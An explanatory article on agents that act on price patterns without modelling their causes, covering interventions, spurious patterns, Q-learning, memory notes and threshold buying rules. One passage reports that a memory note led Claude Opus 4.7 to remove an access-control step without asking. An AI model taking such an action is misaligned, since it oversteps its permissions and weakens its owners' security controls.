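# Agents that learn a pattern without learning its cause: weekly prices and other hidden regularities

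## What does it mean to learn a pattern without learning its cause?

An automated buying agent, a program that decides when to order goods and how many, can learn from past prices which day a good is usually cheapest. It can then move its orders to that day and save money without representing why the price falls. Working out what produces a recurring pattern is usually harder than finding the pattern. Philosophers have argued about the gap between the two since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and it matters in practice to anyone who lets software act on the patterns it finds.

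Take a constructed example. An agent orders 70 units of a good every Thursday, at a price of 120. In its records the price then falls by 3 a day, from 117 on Friday down to 102 on Wednesday, and jumps back to 120 on Thursday. Every week looks the same. A Wednesday order appears to save 18 per unit, which comes to 1,260 a week, or 15% of a bill of 8,400. (Motorists in Perth, Australia, where petrol prices have followed a weekly cycle, face a real version of this choice.)

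At least three causes fit this history exactly:

- A: the sellers jointly raise their prices every Thursday and then undercut one another until the next rise.
- B: the supplier receives fresh stock every Thursday and marks down the old stock until it arrives.
- C: the price jumps on whatever day the agent's own large order reaches the supplier, and drifts down until the next one.

Under A, B and C, the price is 120 minus 3 times the number of days since the last trigger. The trigger is the sellers' chosen day under A, the delivery day under B and the agent's order day under C. In the records all three days are Thursdays, so the formula gives the same prices whichever trigger is real, and the predictions differ only when one of the days moves.

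| What changes | Under A (joint price rise) | Under B (stock clearance) | Under C (the agent's own order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders on Wednesday | It pays 102 and saves 1,260 | It pays 102 and saves 1,260 | The jump moves to Wednesday; it pays 120 and saves nothing |
| The supplier's delivery moves to Monday | The low stays on Wednesday | The low moves to Sunday | The low stays on Wednesday |
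| The sellers pick Monday for their joint rise | The low moves to Sunday | The low stays on Wednesday | The low stays on Wednesday |

The first entry under B assumes that 70 units are a small part of the supplier's stock, so the agent's order does not affect the clearance.

All three columns have the same regularity (or pattern), a relation that recurs in the data, whatever produces it. They differ in the cause (or mechanism), the process that produces the regularity and determines what happens to it when something changes. Trend analysis uses statistics to find drift, cycles and other regularities in past data, but does not address their causes. *Measuring Causality* (2019), a treatment of causal methods for time series, places such work at the level of association, where an analyst links a past event to a future one. An agent that acts on the low Wednesday price without a model of what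 produces it is causally blind. It can still be right, and under A or B it collects its 1,260 every week for as long as the arrangement lasts.

### Seeing a low price and ordering at one

Moving the order is an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable from outside instead of only observing its value. The notation for it, do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define it exactly in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a system by its variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and outside factors, and probabilities for those outside factors. Intervening on X replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

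Their simplest example uses dice. Someone rolls two dice and reports only the sum and the difference. A listener who hears that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0 with probability 1. Suppose instead that the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, an intervention written as do(sum = 2). The probability of a zero difference is then 1/6, the same as before any report, because the reported sum can carry information about the difference but has no effect on it.

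The same distinction applies to the buying agent. P(price | Wednesday) is the distribution of prices on the Wednesdays in the records, where the price is always 102 under A, B and C. The agent needs P(price | do(order on Wednesday)), the distribution of the price it would pay if it were made to order on a Wednesday. That price is 102 under A and B, but 120 under C. The records contain no Wednesday orders, so the agent instead uses the price from Wednesdays when it didn't order. This substitution is a causal assumption, and a program can make it even if nobody wrote it down.

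The error can do more harm than losing a saving. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical case in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if a health official gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The comparison reverses because doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that, in this population, appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those patients and harms the rest.

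Resistance here is a common cause because it makes a patient more likely both to take the drug and to survive. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized from such cases. His principle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, then an earlier event causes both and "screens off" one from the other. Once an observer knows whether the earlier event happened, learning about one of the later events gives no further information about the other. A falling barometer precedes storms because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, so a storm is no less likely if the barometer sticks. Suppose, under B, that the supplier also emails a stock list every Wednesday because the delivery comes on Thursday. The email would predict the low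 price perfectly, but sending it on a Monday would not change Monday's price.

Philosophers dispute how widely the principle applies, and the hardest counterexamples come from quantum mechanics. For a price series, it implies only that a stable link between weekday and price is good evidence of some causal arrangement behind it. The link doesn't indicate which arrangement that is.

### Why more weeks of the same prices do not help

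A longer price history would not show whether A or C is true, because both produce identical histories. Suppose a learner studies the history and must then predict the price of a Wednesday order. It answers 102 with probability q and 120 with probability 1 − q, and q is the same whether A or C is true. The learner errs with probability 1 − q if A is true and with probability q if C is true. These probabilities sum to one, so at least one of them is one half or more. In the worse of the two cases, the learner therefore does no better than a coin toss, however long the history is.

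Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general version for systems of yes-or-no variables. The lower bound on a learner's worst-case error depends on which situations have occurred in the data, not how often. If ordinary operation never produces a certain situation, more data doesn't lower the bound. They also trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit, so a network could read either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, as often as colour-based labels would. Held-out testing is the standard check on a forecasting rule, and the buying agent's weekday forecast would pass it perfectly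 under A, B and C.

This predicament is not very special. According to one part of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, for any causal model there is another that generates the same observational data but predicts a different effect for some intervention. One of their examples uses two fair coins. In the first model, one coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, the patient gets the treatment exactly when the two coins match. Patients recover if the first coin shows heads, and a treated patient also recovers if the first coin shows tails and the second heads. That last case never appears in the observational data, because treated patients always have matching coins. Both models therefore give each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery a probability of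 1/4. But if everyone is given the treatment, half recover in the first model and three quarters in the second. Cause C works in the same way, since its distinctive prediction concerns a Wednesday order and the agent has never placed one.

The theorem allows for causal knowledge but rules out getting it from observation alone. According to *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), it requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write that what is missing can come from expert knowledge about which causal models are plausible, or from a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. A buyer who knows that 70 units are a trivial share of the market can use that knowledge, which is not in the price history, to discount C. A single Wednesday order would also show that C is wrong, but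 it would not distinguish A from B.

The remaining ambiguity can matter when the process that generates the data changes between learning and use, which is called a distribution shift. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) treat the shifts they study as interventions on that process. They measure the damage as regret, which is the expected result of the best available policy minus that of the policy in use. If A is true and the sellers move their joint rise to Monday, Wednesday's price becomes 114 and Sunday's becomes 102, so the Wednesday rule has a regret of 12 per unit, or 840 a week. If B is true, the same decision by the sellers costs the agent nothing. Regret depends on the cause even without a shift. An agent that keeps ordering on Thursdays has a regret of 1,260 a week under A or B, but none under C with one order a week, because every day it could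 choose would cost 120.

### A rule, a model and a stated reason

People often say that an agent "understands" a market when it trades well in it, but they use the word for three different things. The agent may have a rule that works, a correct model of the cause, or a reason that it can state. It can have any one of these without the others.

The rule "Order on Wednesday" works under A or B, but a model is more specific than a rule. Lange and Kording call a model causal if it distinguishes an agent's actions from its observations. A table of average prices by weekday is not causal in this sense, because it has no separate entry for the price when the agent itself orders. They also point out that useful behaviour does not require a causal model. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions to past rewards without representing how its surroundings work, produces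 adaptive behaviour, and many organisms manage with little more.

An agent can even perform almost perfectly with a rule based on the wrong feature. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents trained to find a reward in T-shaped mazes. In the first agent's mazes, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side where the reward lay. The second agent trained on every combination of floor and side. Both agents reached the reward at least 98.7% of the time in mazes of the first kind, so an observer could not have told them apart there. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, the second agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the first agent's success rate dropped to about half because it had been following the floor.

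Johannes Kepler's ellipses, the classic case of a good rule with no model behind it, predicted where the planets would be. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether what a neural network learns is more like Kepler's rule or Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted trajectories accurately even for solar systems not seen in training. When they trained it further to output the force on each planet, the law implied by its answers did not resemble Newton's and changed depending on which part of the data was used.

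This finding applies to one way of building the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result after modest changes. The researchers fed in positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into thousands of bins, and they added noise during training. With a long window on the past, their transformer fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the immediate past, it formed representations of forces. The short window builds in an assumption from physics, since Newton's equations need only the current position and the one before. So the network moved from the regularity towards the cause, but with the help of an assumption the researchers supplied.

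An agent can also have a correct model but no profitable rule to follow. An agent that models C correctly gains nothing by changing its weekday. One that models B correctly may be unable to use its model because the warehouse it serves takes in goods only on Thursdays.

Of these, an agent's stated reasons are the least closely tied to its behavior. Lange and Kording note that people will attribute causes wrongly just to have a workable causal story; someone who hears a loud noise at the moment a light goes out may briefly think the noise caused it. A buying agent built on a language model could attach the sentence "demand is weak in midweek" to every Wednesday order. Under B, the orders would save money even though the sentence would be false. Suppose instead that the agent writes that the supplier clears old stock before the Thursday delivery, which is correct under B, and the delivery then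 moves to Monday. If the agent keeps ordering on Wednesdays, its explanation was true but played no part in choosing the day.

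## How does trend analysis find a weekly price pattern and change what an agent does?

So far the buying agent's price records have repeated exactly, so two weeks of them were enough to show that Wednesday is cheap. Real prices are less regular, so suppose each day's price is its old weekday value plus random noise that is independent from day to day, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6. Tuesday's price is then below Wednesday's in more than a third of weeks. The agent has to average over many weeks to find the pattern, and if it is careless it will also find weekly patterns that do not exist.

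### From daily prices to a weekday pattern

The agent first needs a price for every day, including the days when it buys nothing. If it kept only its invoices, it would have only Thursday prices and nothing to compare them with. *Introduction to Time Series Analysis*, a set of course notes, describes the usual next steps. The analyst plots the series and looks for a trend, a repeating component, sudden changes and outliers, then removes the trend and the repeating component and fits a model to what remains. The buying agent should keep the repeating component, because that is the weekly price pattern.

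Slow drift can distort the comparison between weekdays. Suppose the general price level rises by 0.5 a day and the records begin on a Thursday. Each Wednesday comes six days after the Thursday of its week, so the drift raises the Wednesday average by 3 relative to the Thursday average, and the gap of 18 shrinks to 15. The agent can correct for this by subtracting from each price the average of the seven days centred on it. Each seven-day window contains every weekday once, so the weekly pattern contributes the same amount to every window, and only drift and noise change the average from one window to the next. The first three and last three days have no complete window, so the agent leaves them out. The constructed prices have no drift, so the figures below are uncorrected.

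Eight weeks of records give the agent 56 prices, and it averages the eight for each weekday. Each average has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 6/√8, or about 2.1. The difference between two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/8) = 3. The expected gap between Thursday and Wednesday is 18, or six standard errors, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The expected gap between Tuesday and Wednesday is only 3, or one standard error. After eight weeks the agent can therefore be confident that Wednesday is cheaper than Thursday, but in about one in six eight-week records, Tuesday's average will be lower than Wednesday's.

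Weekday averages take a seven-day cycle for granted. To check this, the agent can correlate each price with the price seven days earlier. The weekday values lie 9, 6, 3, 0, −3, −6 and −9 away from their mean of 111. The average of the squares of these numbers is 36, which is the variance of the weekly pattern and also, in this example, the variance of the noise. A single price therefore has a variance of 72. Two prices seven days apart share the weekday value but not the noise, so their covariance is 36 and their correlation is

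36 / (36 + 36) = 0.5.

At lags of one to six days the correlations are 0.125, −0.125, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and 0.125, so the seven-day lag stands out. With 56 days of pure noise, the estimated correlation at any one lag would fall within about 0.26 of zero 95% of the time. If the cycle lasted ten days, the correlation would peak at ten, and the weekday averages would be nearly equal over a long record. The textbook section *Autocorrelation* explains that a trend makes the correlations at short lags large and positive because neighbouring prices are close in size. An agent that doesn't remove the trend from its data can therefore see high correlations at every short lag and miss the peak at seven.

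A regression puts these steps into one equation:

price on day t = a + b·t + c₁·Fri + c₂·Sat + c₃·Sun + c₄·Mon + c₅·Tue + c₆·Wed + error

Here Fri equals 1 on Fridays and 0 on other days, and the other weekday terms work the same way. The coefficient b measures steady drift. Thursday has no term because it is the reference day, so a is the Thursday level and c₆ estimates the Wednesday difference of −18. The analyst can instead give all seven weekdays a term and drop a. The regression fails if it keeps both a and all seven terms, a mistake that the course slides *Time Series Linear Models* call the dummy variable trap. Because the seven terms always add up to 1, the program could raise a by any amount, lower every weekday coefficient by the same amount and fit the data equally well.

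With no drift term, the regression only reproduces the weekday averages. It becomes useful when the agent also wants to allow for other things, such as drift or public holidays. However, ordinary regression understates the standard errors when the errors are correlated over time, according to *Linear Models, GLS, and Seasonal Indicator Variables*, another set of course materials. If a supplier ran a promotion on four Wednesdays in a row, the eight Wednesdays would provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes. The standard remedy is generalized least squares, a form of regression that estimates the correlation and allows for it.

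Finally, the agent fits the weekday averages on eight weeks and tests them by predicting the next four, which it held back. The expected squared error of each prediction is 40.5, of which 36 comes from the new day's noise and 4.5 from errors in the averages. Always predicting the overall average would give an expected squared error of about 72.6. If the prices had no weekly pattern, the weekday forecast would do worse, with an expected squared error of 40.5 against 36.6 for the overall average, so the test can expose a pattern that the agent has read into noise.

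### Patterns that a search finds in pure noise

The seven days of the week make 21 pairs. Suppose an agent compares every pair with a 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. If the prices vary only by noise, about one comparison (21 × 0.05) will pass on average. These false positives come in clusters, because one unusually low average produces several large gaps at once. With seven independent averages and a known noise level, the chance that at least one pair passes is about 44%.

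An agent trying to save money picks the largest price gap between days of the week, which makes it more likely to mistake noise for a pattern. If prices vary only at random, with a standard deviation of 6, the highest day-of-the-week average after eight weeks exceeds the lowest by 5.7 on average. For an agent buying 70 units a week, this looks like a saving of about 400 a week, but switching days would save nothing on average.

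The number of comparisons grows quickly if the agent doesn't know the length of the cycle and tries several. A cycle of L days has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of positions to compare. Cycle lengths from 2 to 30 days give 4,495 pairs in total, and about 225 of them would appear significant at the 5% level even if the prices were pure noise.

Researchers had reported that stock returns were unusual on certain weekdays, in certain months and around holidays, and the best-known finding was that stocks did badly on Mondays. *Dangers of Data-Driven Inference* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) examined how impressive the best of these patterns was, given how many people had searched the same data. The study tested 9,452 calendar rules that investors could plausibly have tried, using daily values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1996. The best rule stayed out of the market on Mondays and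 returned 8.66% a year, against 4.63% for holding stocks throughout. Tested alone, it had a p-value below 0.002, meaning that a rule with no real advantage would do this well less than once in 500 times.

Their correction, White's Reality Check, tests the best rule while accounting for all the rules they tried. They made 500 artificial histories by resampling blocks of the real history that averaged about ten days. From each rule's gain in an artificial history they subtracted its gain in the real one, which removes any true advantage and leaves only luck. They then took the largest remaining gain in each artificial history. In 24% of the histories, it was at least as large as the Monday rule's actual gain, so the corrected p-value was 0.24.

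Adding a rule that closely resembles others already in the set barely affects this correction, because the resampling preserves how their returns move together. This limits how much thousands of silly rules can hide a good one. Sullivan and colleagues also tried much smaller sets. For 1962–1978, a period in which earlier researchers had reported the Monday effect, the rule's p-value was almost zero when tested alone but over 0.21 when corrected for a set of just 20 weekday rules. In two samples that started in 1953, it rose only to about 0.06, so the evidence for those years is borderline.

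In a further test on new data from 1987 to 1996, the Monday rule would have earned 10.2% a year, less than the 11.6% from holding stocks. This could mean the pattern had never been real or that it had ended, and the figures don't show which.

The simplest way for the buying agent to protect itself is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 21 pairs, a gap must then exceed about 9.1 instead of 5.9. The correction is cautious because it ignores the overlap between comparisons, but the true gap of 18 passes easily. It would pass even if the agent had searched all 4,495 pairs, which would require a gap of about 13.2. Collecting more weeks also helps, since 32 weeks of records would halve the standard error to 1.5. The agent can also choose its hypothesis in advance. If it decides to test only Thursday against Wednesday before it looks at the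 data, it makes one comparison and needs no correction.

Weeks held back for testing are useful only if the agent uses them sparingly. If it tries 50 rules on the same four weeks and keeps the best one, it has used those weeks to choose the rule, so they are no longer an independent test of it. Prices from a second supplier are also weaker confirmation than they seem when both suppliers react to the same events.

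A weekly cycle in the price of a good is more plausible than a calendar pattern in stock returns, because many suppliers deliver, restock and set prices weekly, while standard finance theory gives little reason for returns to depend on the weekday. Seven days is therefore a sensible cycle length to test first for goods, whichever of these schedules is the cause.

### From the pattern to the order

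A forecasting program, a reinforcement learner and a language-model agent can all end up ordering on Wednesdays through different methods, and none of them has to work out why prices are low that day.

The forecasting program is the simplest. It stores seven average prices, multiplies each by 70 units and schedules the order for the day with the lowest total. If noise in the averages leads it to pick Tuesday, it pays 3 more per unit than on the cheapest day, or 210 a week, but still saves 1,050 compared with Thursday. It follows the schedule until someone updates the averages or an alarm signals that the pattern has ended.

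Forecasters have good reason to leave causes out. *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a textbook section, describes a hypothetical company whose sales suffer when a new competitor arrives just as the economy weakens. A forecaster cannot separate the two effects, but this is not really a problem for forecasting. The buying program needs more than a good forecast, though, because its own order might change the price, and its code doesn't check for this.

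A reinforcement learner works from rewards instead of a price history. Suppose that it sees the weekday and can either order or wait, that its week starts on Thursday, and that it must order on Wednesday if it has not done so by then. An order earns a reward equal to the saving per unit compared with 120, and waiting earns nothing. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a on each weekday s. All values start at 0, and after every action it applies the update used in Q-learning, a standard method:

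Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next day, and the maximum is the value of the best action available on that day. An order ends the week, so the maximum is then 0. The step size α controls how far one result moves the old value.

Take α = 0.5, ignore the noise, and let the agent experiment by waiting until Wednesday every week. On the first Wednesday it pays 102 and receives a reward of 18, so the value of ordering on Wednesday rises from 0 to 0.5 × 18 = 9. The next Tuesday it waits again, and the value of waiting moves halfway from 0 to 9, which is 4.5. The values then develop as follows:

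| After week | Order on Wednesday | Wait on Tuesday | Wait on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.75 | 9.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 16.88 | 12.38 | 5.63 |

The value of the Wednesday price spreads back by one day each week. In week seven it reaches Thursday, where waiting is worth 0.14 and ordering is still worth 0, so a learner that always picks the action with the higher value would now wait. Over time, the value of waiting approaches 18 on every day, while ordering before Wednesday never earns more than 15.

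Whether the agent finds the weekly pattern depends on which days it tries. If it had ordered on the first Thursday, received a reward of 0 and never tried anything else, it could have gone on ordering on Thursdays forever. It also needs to see the weekday or something that tracks it. Otherwise it cannot treat Wednesday differently from Thursday, however long it trains. Random variation in prices can also hide the pattern. With a step size of 0.5, it keeps the agent's estimate of the value of a Wednesday order fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 3.5, more than the true gap between Tuesday and Wednesday. A step size of 0.1 cuts this to about 1.4, but the agent then takes longer to learn and to respond if the prices change.

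The learner has one advantage over the forecasting program, because its rewards come from prices it has paid. Under C, where its own order triggers the jump, it would find no saving on Wednesdays, so it would avoid the forecasting program's mistake without a model of the supplier.

An agent built on a language model can find the pattern by querying a database and save it as a written note for later use. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had such agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, with a 19-table business database they could query. At the start of each simulated week, the test software cleared the record of the agents' earlier actions and kept only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agents could edit. Demand followed a hidden calendar cycle, so the same advertising budget attracted more customers at some times than at others. An agent could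 profit by noticing the cycle and recording the good weeks in its memory file.

The buying agent would query its database for the average price on each weekday and write "Prices are lowest on Wednesdays, so order then" in its memory file. A week later, the agent orders on Wednesday because it has that note in its context, even though the prices are no longer there. The underlying model has not changed. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes this kind of learning as a fixed policy with a growing memory, in which the agent reads the task, its own actions and the outcome, then writes a lesson and adds it to the memory. The note about Wednesdays doesn't record how many other queries the agent ran before it found this pattern, so a later reader, including the agent itself, cannot correct for the search.

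Designers often give such notes a fixed format. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), an entry has a name, a summary and either details or a list of steps. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) stores each lesson as a condition, a mistake to avoid and a remedy. The Wednesday rule fits both formats even if it doesn't mention the supplier. An agent could add an explanation under "details", but it doesn't have to.

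An agent can also apply a note to cases that the evidence behind it doesn't cover. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note about deleting a scratch file led Claude Opus 4.7 to remove an access-control step without asking. A buying agent could make a similar but milder mistake by ordering every product on Wednesdays after checking the prices of only one.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* also counts how often an attempt succeeded after an agent had seen a given lesson. This count can mislead, because the Wednesday note is credited with a success whenever the goods arrive on time, whether or not it saves any money. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found this problem in agents that write and judge their own lessons. One agent had written a rule that it must always give a concrete answer when it marked a task as complete, although many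 tasks called for no answer. With rules of this kind in its instructions, the model gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. Yet the part of the system that reviewed lessons had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It reviewed only attempts that used the rule, so it had no others to compare them with.

Pham and colleagues used random assignment to make the comparison. They sorted each agent's lessons into eight groups and randomly included or left out each group on every practice task. They then measured a group's contribution as the difference in success between tasks with it and tasks without it. They kept the groups that helped and used new practice tasks to choose among the trimmed sets, the full sets and no lessons at all. Average success rose to 66.9 out of 100, compared with 55.5 with all the lessons and 54.1 with none. The buying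 agent's Wednesday note could be tested the same way, by hiding it in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the bills. The agent could then keep the note only if it saves money.

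## When is the pattern alone enough for a good decision?

Some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two choices about rain. Someone who sees clouds before work and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect forecast would not show.

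### Splitting the payoff into prediction and causation

The difference has an exact form. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the decision, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the decision-maker can calculate once X₀ and Y are known. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the decision, with the outcome Y held fixed. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so someone has to predict Y. The term after the plus sign is the effect that runs through the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the second term is zero and carrying one is a pure prediction problem. Leaving aside the effort and expense, a rain dance can help only by changing the weather, so it is a pure causal problem.

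The buying agent chooses between whole days, but its payoff splits in the same way. The prediction part is the 1,260 that a Wednesday order saves at the recorded prices. The causation part is the gain or loss on 70 units if moving the order to Wednesday changes that day's price. It is zero under A (the sellers' joint price rise) and B (the stock clearance). Under C, the agent's own order raises Wednesday's price by 18, so the causation part is −1,260, which cancels the saving.

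Economists call a buyer a price taker if its orders are too small to move the price. Such a buyer needs only a forecast to choose the day. A forecast can also be enough when the buyer's orders have a small effect on the price. Suppose the agent's order adds k to the price on whatever day it arrives. Thursday's recorded price of 120 already includes that effect, and a Wednesday order would cost 102 + k, so moving the order from Thursday to Wednesday saves money if k is below 18.

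Estimates used only for prediction also don't need to be unbiased. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. Ordinary least squares keeps the 4 because it is designed to give unbiased estimates, but a forecaster would do better to shrink it, perhaps to zero. The buying agent could similarly pull each of its eight-week averages about a tenth of the way towards the overall mean. It would then understate every difference between weekdays, but the ranking of the days would not change and its expected squared forecast error would fall slightly, from 40.5 to about 40.1.

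Their main example is surgery. Replacing a hip or knee brings benefits over years but takes months to recover from, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients who had such operations in 2010 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Between one and twelve months after surgery 4.2% died, roughly the normal rate for Medicare patients over a year. The researchers then trained a model on 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and ranked the other 32,695 by predicted risk. Among the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died in that period, according to the table of results. (The text says 56%, but the lower figure fits better with the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of futile operations.)

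In a simulation, the researchers reassigned operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients with lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The model doesn't explain why any patient died, but that explanation isn't needed to decide whom to operate on.

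Broader evidence suggests that decisions guided by algorithms can be worthwhile. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. All of them had an infinite "marginal value of public funds", meaning they produced benefits at no net cost to the government. The researchers conclude that such algorithms deserve much more development and careful evaluation, without recommending that governments expand the ones they studied.

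### Four conditions for the Wednesday rule

The agent uses past Wednesday prices to forecast what it will pay on future Wednesdays. The forecast can go wrong if the agent's order changes the price, if the process behind the prices changes, or if the agent does something its records don't cover. How much an error matters depends on what it costs and whether the agent can undo it. The Wednesday rule is therefore sound when four conditions hold:

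- The order does not move the price, or moves it by much less than the saving.
- The process that produces the prices stays as it was.
- The choice lies within what the agent has observed. Its records cover ordinary weeks and orders of 70 units, so they are a poor guide to a public holiday or an order of 280.
- A mistake is cheap and reversible.

| Condition | Under A (joint price rise) | Under B (stock clearance) | Under C (the agent's own order) |
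|---|---|---|---|
| The order does not move the price | Holds if 70 units are a small share of the market | Holds if 70 units are a small part of the old stock | Fails |
| The process stays as it was | Holds until the sellers pick another day or stop acting together | Holds until the delivery day changes | Can hold forever, but the rule still saves nothing |
| The choice lies within what the agent has observed | Holds for 70 units, and probably for 280 | Holds for 70 units, but 280 might exhaust the old stock | Fails, because the agent has only ordered on Thursdays |
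| A mistake is cheap | If the rise moves to Monday, Wednesday costs 210 a week more than Thursday | If the delivery moves to Monday, Wednesday costs 210 a week more than Thursday | Wednesday costs the same as Thursday |

Strictly, the records don't cover a Wednesday order under A or B either, but this doesn't matter if the order has no effect on the price.

The figures in the last row are small because the agent can go back to Thursdays at any time. Suppose the warehouse charges 400 a week to receive goods on a different day. Under A or B, the agent still gains 860 a week, or 44,720 a year. If it can cancel after one week, it risks only 400, and trying Wednesday has a positive expected value unless the probability of C is above 99%. If the warehouse requires a one-year contract, the agent risks 20,800, and that threshold falls to 68%. With the same prices and the same pattern, the agent needs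 much better evidence that its order won't move the price before it makes the longer commitment.

### Buying when the price is low enough

An agent with a fixed weekday rule ignores today's price, while one with a threshold rule buys as soon as the price falls to a certain level. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (2022) explains that this level is the price at which buying now and waiting are equally good for the buyer. The paper proves that for any random pricing plan, some threshold rule is a best response. To work out the thresholds, the buyer needs the probabilities of future prices, but not the seller's reasons.

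Suppose the buying agent's weekday prices have the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 6), and the agent has enough spare stock to order on any day but must order by Wednesday. It expects to pay 102 on Wednesday, so on Tuesday it should accept any price below 102, which it will find on 31% of Tuesdays. The chance of a cheap Tuesday lowers the expected price from Tuesday onwards to 100.8, so on Monday the agent should accept any price below that. Working back to Thursday in the same way gives an expected price of about 100.35, which saves about another 115 a week compared with always ordering on Wednesday.

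*Timing When to Buy* (Agrawal, Ieong and Velu, 2011) presents three strategies for timing a purchase, one of which uses this backward reasoning. All three treat the price forecast as a black box. In the paper's example, a product costs 100 today and is equally likely to cost 95 or 105 on each of the next two days. The average future price is also 100, so comparing averages gives no reason to wait. But a shopper who waits can buy tomorrow if the price is 95 and otherwise buy the day after, paying 97.5 on average. The paper's calculations also count the loss from going without the product while waiting. In tests on electronic goods, the best strategy achieved 90% of the maximum possible gains.

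Shoppers can use a price threshold without knowing what causes prices to drop. Amazon's Auto Buy feature orders an item when its price reaches a level the customer has chosen, and Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* suggests basing that level on the price history. If an item costs $100 now but has repeatedly dropped to $75, the sensible target is $75.

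*Strategic Buying Agents* (Fu and Hu, 2026) derives threshold rules for an automated agent that must buy one item within a limited time. It considers three levels of knowledge about prices.

In the case with the most knowledge, the agent knows the full distribution of new prices, and that distribution does not change. Price changes arrive as a Poisson process, so a change is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The agent's behaviour affects neither the timing nor the size of the changes. Its best threshold, the highest price it should accept, depends on the time left and solves a differential equation. The threshold rises as the deadline approaches because the agent can expect fewer price changes in the time left.

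An agent may instead know how often prices change but be unsure of their distribution. It then starts with a set of beliefs about the distribution, and updates them and its threshold as it sees new prices. Fu and Hu also calculate a limit on how much the agent would gain from knowing the true distribution.

An agent with the least knowledge knows only an upper and a lower bound on the price. Fu and Hu show that it can get the best worst-case guarantees by choosing its threshold at random, but a simpler fixed threshold also gives a useful guarantee. If prices lie between 102 and 120, the agent can set its threshold at √(102 × 120), or about 110.6. If it buys at or below that level, it pays at most 110.6/102 times the lowest price. If the price never falls that far, every price was above 110.6, so it pays at most 120/110.6 times the lowest price. The two ratios are equal, so the agent never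 pays more than about 8.5% above the lowest price that appeared.

Fu and Hu tested their rules on Amazon price histories for 367 items, with 48,933 price observations. They scored each rule by normalized consumer surplus, a rescaled measure of the gap between what an item is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. The scores can be used to compare the rules, but they are not amounts of money saved. The rule for a known distribution and the rule that learned the distribution as it went along both performed competitively on average, so not knowing the distribution at the start did little harm. The most cautious rule, which used only price bounds, gave the best protection against bad outcomes: it did best at the 10th percentile, the level that nine out of ten results exceed. Language models did better at choosing among the rules and selecting past prices to calibrate them than at deciding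 directly whether to buy or wait.

The assumption of randomly timed changes fits a weekly cycle poorly. Suppose the buying agent knows that its seven noise-free prices occur equally often but treats each day's price as a fresh random draw. Starting on Thursday, it would buy on Monday at 108, as would an agent that used the fixed threshold of 110.6. Either agent saves 840 a week compared with buying on Thursday, two thirds of what the Wednesday rule saves. The remaining 420 comes from knowing the order of the prices, which is still only knowledge of a pattern.

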